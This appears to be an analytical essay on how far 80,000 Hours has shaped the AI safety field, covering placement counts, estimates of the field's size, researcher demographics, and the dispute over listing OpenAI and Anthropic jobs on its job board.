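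Placement counts also leave out readers who start working in AI safety years later by another route. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the main year in which they use its services. These readers count as plan changes only if the organisation hears about them. In April 2019 it removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40% for around eight months. People who change their plans are much more likely to complete its impact survey if they get the newsletter, so the removal probably reduced the number of plan changes it heard about.

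Knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise wouldn't settle how to divide the credit. In an example from the appendix to the 2018 review, Group A spends 49 hours helping Sally change career and Group B spends one hour, and she wouldn't have changed without help from both. Each group can truthfully claim the whole change, so honest counts from several groups could add up to far more people than ever entered the field. If either group's help would have been enough by itself, neither made a difference on this way of counting, even though Sally got help.

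### Comparing the counts with the size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The figures are based on a list of organisations and an intuitive guess at how many people each one had, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

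That is probably too low for the AI companies. The author estimated that 30 people worked on safety at Google DeepMind, while a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. The author also acknowledged that many staff at these companies may work on safety some of the time. Another commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising, and suggested that the current count of technical staff might need to increase by 50% to 100%. Some of those revisions came from a change in the author's model of how organisations grow, so they aren't all evidence that people were missed. 80,000 Hours' estimate is higher still, at a few thousand people working on the risks of advanced AI.

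Dividing the 181 placements by 1,100, which gives about 16%, is not a reliable way to estimate 80,000 Hours' share of the field. The placements cover all causes and include fellowships and volunteering, while the 1,100 is an estimate of full-time work in AI safety. Some of the 181 were probably in the field already, and others may have left it since. People who arrived through 80,000 Hours in earlier years are in the 1,100 but not in the 181. The same method applied to the 3,000 reported plan changes would give a share of about 270%.

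A census of everyone at a fixed list of employers would give much better evidence if it asked how they first heard of AI safety, what persuaded them to work on it and how they found their first job in the field. Nobody independent of the organisations that recruit or fund AI safety workers appears to have published one.

Even a census would rely on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise. An experiment could avoid this. 80,000 Hours turns down most people who apply for advice, so it could choose at random among the borderline applicants and, a few years later, compare the jobs of those it advised with the jobs of those it turned down. In its 2014 analysis, 80,000 Hours said it would consider a randomised trial of its coaching, but it doesn't seem to have published one. Such a trial wouldn't measure the website's influence on people before they applied. Among 39 people with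 10-point changes in 2018, 21 named 80,000 Hours' online research as the most important cause, and 12 named advising.

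## Did 80,000 Hours shape who works in AI safety and where they work?

Even a few hundred recruits could change a field of a few thousand people if they were very similar, or if most went to the same few employers. People make two claims of this kind about 80,000 Hours, and either could be true without the other. One is that it made the field more uniform in background and outlook. The other is that it sent people who care about safety to the companies building the most dangerous systems.

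### Whom 80,000 Hours tries to reach

In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours describes its target audience as English-speaking students and professionals around the world, typically aged 18 to 45, who have unusually high ability and are open to an impartially altruistic way of thinking. Impartial altruism means caring equally about everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, and 80,000 Hours extends it to animals and possible digital minds. The website is aimed mostly at the younger end of the age range, while the advisors and the video team try to cover all of it.

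80,000 Hours says it is choosy because a few people achieve far more than the rest in the most important fields, and these people tend to show a lot of potential when young and to be open to this way of thinking. It also thinks younger people are more willing to change careers, although older people can often contribute sooner.

This could make the field more uniform in two ways. 80,000 Hours could select people who are already alike, and it could then teach them the same ideas, such as longtermism and ranking problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Selection is strictest in advising, where staff wrote the criteria and most applicants don't get a call. It is much looser on the website, since anyone can read an article and an extra reader costs almost nothing.

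80,000 Hours may also have made the field more varied than it would be if student groups at Oxford and Stanford had done all the recruiting. It says its audience is much wider than the effective altruism movement, and a YouTube film with three million views must reach many people who would never have joined one of those groups.

### How alike are the people in the field?

The most detailed data on technical researchers comes from AE Studio, a company that does some research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) compares about 125 alignment researchers with about 250 effective altruists who don't do technical alignment work.

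| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men for each woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
| Age of the majority | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Politically progressive to some extent | About 55% | About 80% |
| Self-described conservatives | 4 people | 2 people |
| Involved for two years or more | About 40% | About 65% |

The alignment researchers were mostly young men, and almost none were conservative. Around two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. But they weren't much like the effective altruists. On a standard questionnaire about moral values, the effective altruists cared significantly more about compassion, and they tended not to value liberty, while the researchers tended to value it. If 80,000 Hours had filled the field with typical members of its own movement, the two groups should have been more similar.

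The shortage of women probably has a more ordinary explanation, because men also dominate the fields that technical researchers come from. According to MATS, a training fellowship, roughly 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men. Among the 719 MATS applicants who gave their gender, AI governance was the interest that attracted women most relative to men, so the nine-to-one ratio shouldn't be applied to policy staff.

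Researchers also overestimated how much their colleagues agreed on some subjects. They thought their colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with work on more capable AI and expected AGI within five years, but most respondents in 2024 believed neither.

One commenter, who had started the survey and abandoned it, suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people who placed a low value on their time, and that many had no full-time job in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. About 18% helped lead an alignment organisation, and the employers they named included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

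That answers the complaint about seniority reasonably well, but how AE Studio recruited its respondents is a bigger problem. It found virtually all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Google DeepMind, which has one of the larger safety teams, isn't on the list of employers that respondents named. A safety engineer who came from an ordinary machine learning team and never reads either site would probably not have seen the survey. By missing people like this, the survey probably makes the field look more uniform than it is, as does Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which invited only people its contacts had recommended.

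Worry about AI is common among AI researchers, so it isn't a sign that someone has been reading 80,000 Hours. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of whom were academics who didn't work for AI companies. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it, and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Evidence of 80,000 Hours' influence on the field would have to come from something less common, such as longtermism or a habit of choosing jobs by their expected impact.

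### Who else chose similar people?

Funders could have produced the same pattern. According to the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. A grantmaker with firm ideas about what makes a good researcher could narrow a field without a careers service. AE Studio noticed a similar pattern among effective altruists, whose best-funded causes matched what they thought their community favoured more closely than what they favoured themselves. The two explanations aren't completely separate, though, because Open Philanthropy pays for most of 80,000 Hours.

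Employers also influence who works in AI safety. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, says applicants with great credentials often aren't a fit because the roles require a lot of context in effective altruism or AI safety. An employer that hires this way will end up with like-minded staff wherever it advertises. Anthropic's early years are probably the clearest example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. 80,000 Hours may have introduced some of them to that community, but the founders presumably already knew a lot of the people they wanted.

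University groups and online forums also bring together people with similar interests. The forum post *Three possible futures for the EA movement* describes AI safety groups often displacing effective altruism groups on campuses. 80,000 Hours still considers itself part of the effective altruism movement, so if people who entered AI safety recently are less attached to the movement than those who entered in 2018, that would suggest the campus groups matter a good deal.

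Finally, 80,000 Hours may mostly attract people who already lean towards its views. It looks for people open to impartial altruism, and someone who finds that idea silly is unlikely to read ten articles based on it.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by comparing people who took similar jobs at the same employer in the same year, some of whom had used 80,000 Hours beforehand and some of whom hadn't. If the users' views were no more alike than the non-users' views, the employer's hiring would be the better explanation. If they were more alike, the researcher would still need to know what the users believed before they found 80,000 Hours. A randomised trial among borderline applicants for advice would avoid that problem, as long as it recorded people's views as well as their jobs. The researcher could test funders' influence by comparing organisations that depend on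 Coefficient Giving's grants with ones that don't, such as government institutes.

Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons. There is good evidence that 80,000 Hours looks for a particular kind of person, but almost no evidence on whether the field would be more varied without it.

Some effective altruists complain instead that AI has drawn people away from other causes. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, for example, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours has surely contributed to this, given its change of focus, but so have funders and the speed of AI progress. The effective altruists in AE Studio's sample still rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk.

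### The argument over the job board

On the second claim, 80,000 Hours has been open about helping people get jobs at AI companies, and some people objected to this early on. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a letter its author sent to 80,000 Hours staff nine months earlier. In it, the author complained that OpenAI's rapid scaling had led Google and others to copy it, that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way, and that the job board gave applicants no warning about either company's record. The author also thought some of the listed jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work.

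The dispute became much more prominent in July 2024, when Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, published *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Arnold wrote that the company had provided far less than that and had disbanded the team when one of its leaders left. He also objected to agreements that barred former staff from criticising the company, and cited former board member Helen Toner's account that the chief executive had misled the board.

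Arnold thought that someone with a clear plan, and enough experience to keep their own judgement, might do some good at OpenAI. But Arnold thought this took much more skill and background knowledge than a job board could screen for. Arnold chose 80,000 Hours as the target because its board seemed to be the largest channel for effective altruists into such jobs. Arnold also thought, with less confidence, that the board should stop advertising jobs at Anthropic.

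Barnes replied in the comments, agreeing that OpenAI had been manipulative and saying he had lost confidence that it would prioritize preventing existential risks. But he defended the listings, saying that the board recommends roles and doesn't endorse employers. After news stories about OpenAI a month earlier, he had already cut its listings to information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of the jobs the company advertises. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, people in its security team could still do important work by keeping its models from leaking to competitors.

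Arnold was willing to leave the security jobs aside, but questioned Barnes harder about the safety jobs. He asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI labelled a job "alignment" when it was really about making its products more capable, and put the chance of this at 60% for one job then on the board. Barnes answered that he didn't list some safety-sounding roles at OpenAI for that reason. He judged the others mainly by the stated purpose of the team, and would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year or made its official goal less focused on safety. Arnold thought this relied too much on the word of a company that had already broken commitments.

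The exchange led to only a small change. Barnes rewrote the short notes that accompany listings at these companies, which Arnold called an improvement but still insufficient. 80,000 Hours had already cut back its OpenAI listings before the post, and it kept OpenAI on the board afterwards. Barnes also said 80,000 Hours was revising its longer article on working at an AI company. Arnold did not object to 80,000 Hours keeping such an article, because it discussed the decision with some nuance, but thought its description of OpenAI as inclined towards safety was now plainly wrong.

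Another commenter questioned whether the listings make any difference. OpenAI is so well known that someone who learns of its jobs only from 80,000 Hours probably isn't the person to improve its safety work. The listing is more likely to matter to somebody who already knows about the job, is hesitating, and takes its presence on the board as a sign of approval. Keeping or removing OpenAI would achieve little if the board has little influence. If the board does have influence, a good part of it may come from the endorsement that Barnes says he isn't giving.

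There is some evidence that readers misunderstand the board. In an earlier 140-vote Twitter poll of effective altruists, 55% said they hadn't known that the board mixed jobs that do good directly with jobs meant for building skills, and said that this was important. The critic who ran the poll considered the problem mostly fixed in September 2023 but found the board misleading again in August 2026. Twitter polls are unreliable, but nobody seems to have run a proper survey of the board's users on this.

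80,000 Hours can't have supplied more than a small part of these companies' total workforce. Anthropic has over 5,000 employees, so even if all of the roughly 181 placements in 80,000 Hours' recent employer survey had been there, they would make up less than 4% of its staff. The share could be much higher within the safety teams, which are a small part of each company, but there are no public figures to check this.

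### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies?

Whether these hires did harm depends on whether safety staff speed up the development they want to make safe, as critics worry. Arnold thought OpenAI had come to define alignment as nearly the same thing as improving its current products, and Barnes saw an extra risk that work in its Safety Systems team would blend into product work. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey generally disagreed that people should avoid safety research if it might make AI more capable, though a number of them worked at AI companies.

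Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Critics call this safetywashing, and Arnold thought it harmed the staff as well, by giving them a distorted idea of what safety research is.

People who take safety jobs at AI companies may also lose some independence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from 80,000 Hours' main funder to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his Anthropic shares lose their value, but recognised that the shares might still distort his incentives. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post asked why he would accept them at all, when the job could require him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The problem has grown since Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its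 market value reached about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading, before slipping towards $1 trillion. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains that the IPO has made billionaires and multimillionaires of staff who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

Defenders of working at these companies argue that somebody will get the job anyway. One participant in the job board debate argued that OpenAI will hire a highly qualified person whatever 80,000 Hours does, so the board may as well try to make it a person who cares about safety. This argument is most convincing for jobs with several strong applicants. Defenders also argue that some safety work has to happen inside the companies, because outsiders can't change how a company trains its next system or delay its release.

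Insiders may also be able to influence decisions, or speak publicly with more authority than outsiders. 80,000 Hours now relies heavily on this argument. On a 2026 page, it offers career advice to people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI, or who expect to soon, and tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It says there are dozens of examples of current and former employees using that influence, and gives three from OpenAI. Some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led it to make clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left to found the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the AI 2027 report.

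Only one of these cases involves people changing a company from within. Leung and Kokotajlo had their influence after leaving OpenAI, so their careers show that a job there can be good preparation for work elsewhere, which is a weaker argument for staying. The same applies to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Whether former staff are free to speak out also depends on their contracts, as OpenAI's agreements showed.

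Unlike the job board, the page's advice for these companies' existing staff doesn't necessarily send the companies anyone new. It could lead someone to stay and push for changes, or to leave for a government institute. But the page also invites people who are about to join.

Criticism of effective altruism's links with the AI industry has grown since Anthropic went public. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement's ties to AI companies leave it unable to stop them, that it is too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should take the lead instead. This criticism is aimed at the whole movement, and it would be a stretch to treat it as evidence about 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is part of the movement and has helped people get jobs at these companies, but the ties also come from founders, investors and staff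 who got there in other ways.

People concerned about AI safety are also divided over Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent figures broke with the company in the months before it went public. One of them, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler has worked on safety both inside a frontier AI company and outside, where he now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for such companies.
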